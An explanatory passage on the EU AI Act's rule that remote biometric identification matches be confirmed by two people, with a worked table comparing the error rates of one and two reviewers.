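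For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police photograph, Article 14 goes further. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose that matches are right 95% of the time, and that each reviewer accepts half of the wrong matches and rejects 2% of the right ones. If the two reviewers make their mistakes independently, the results per 1,000 matches are:

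| | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong matches accepted | 25 | 12.5 |
| Right matches rejected | 19 | about 38 |
| All errors | 44 | about 50 |

The second reviewer halves the number of people wrongly identified but slightly increases the total number of errors. Adding the second reviewer makes sense if acting against the wrong person is much worse than missing the right one. The benefit will be smaller in practice if both reviewers see the same proposed match, because a resemblance that misleads one will often mislead the other.
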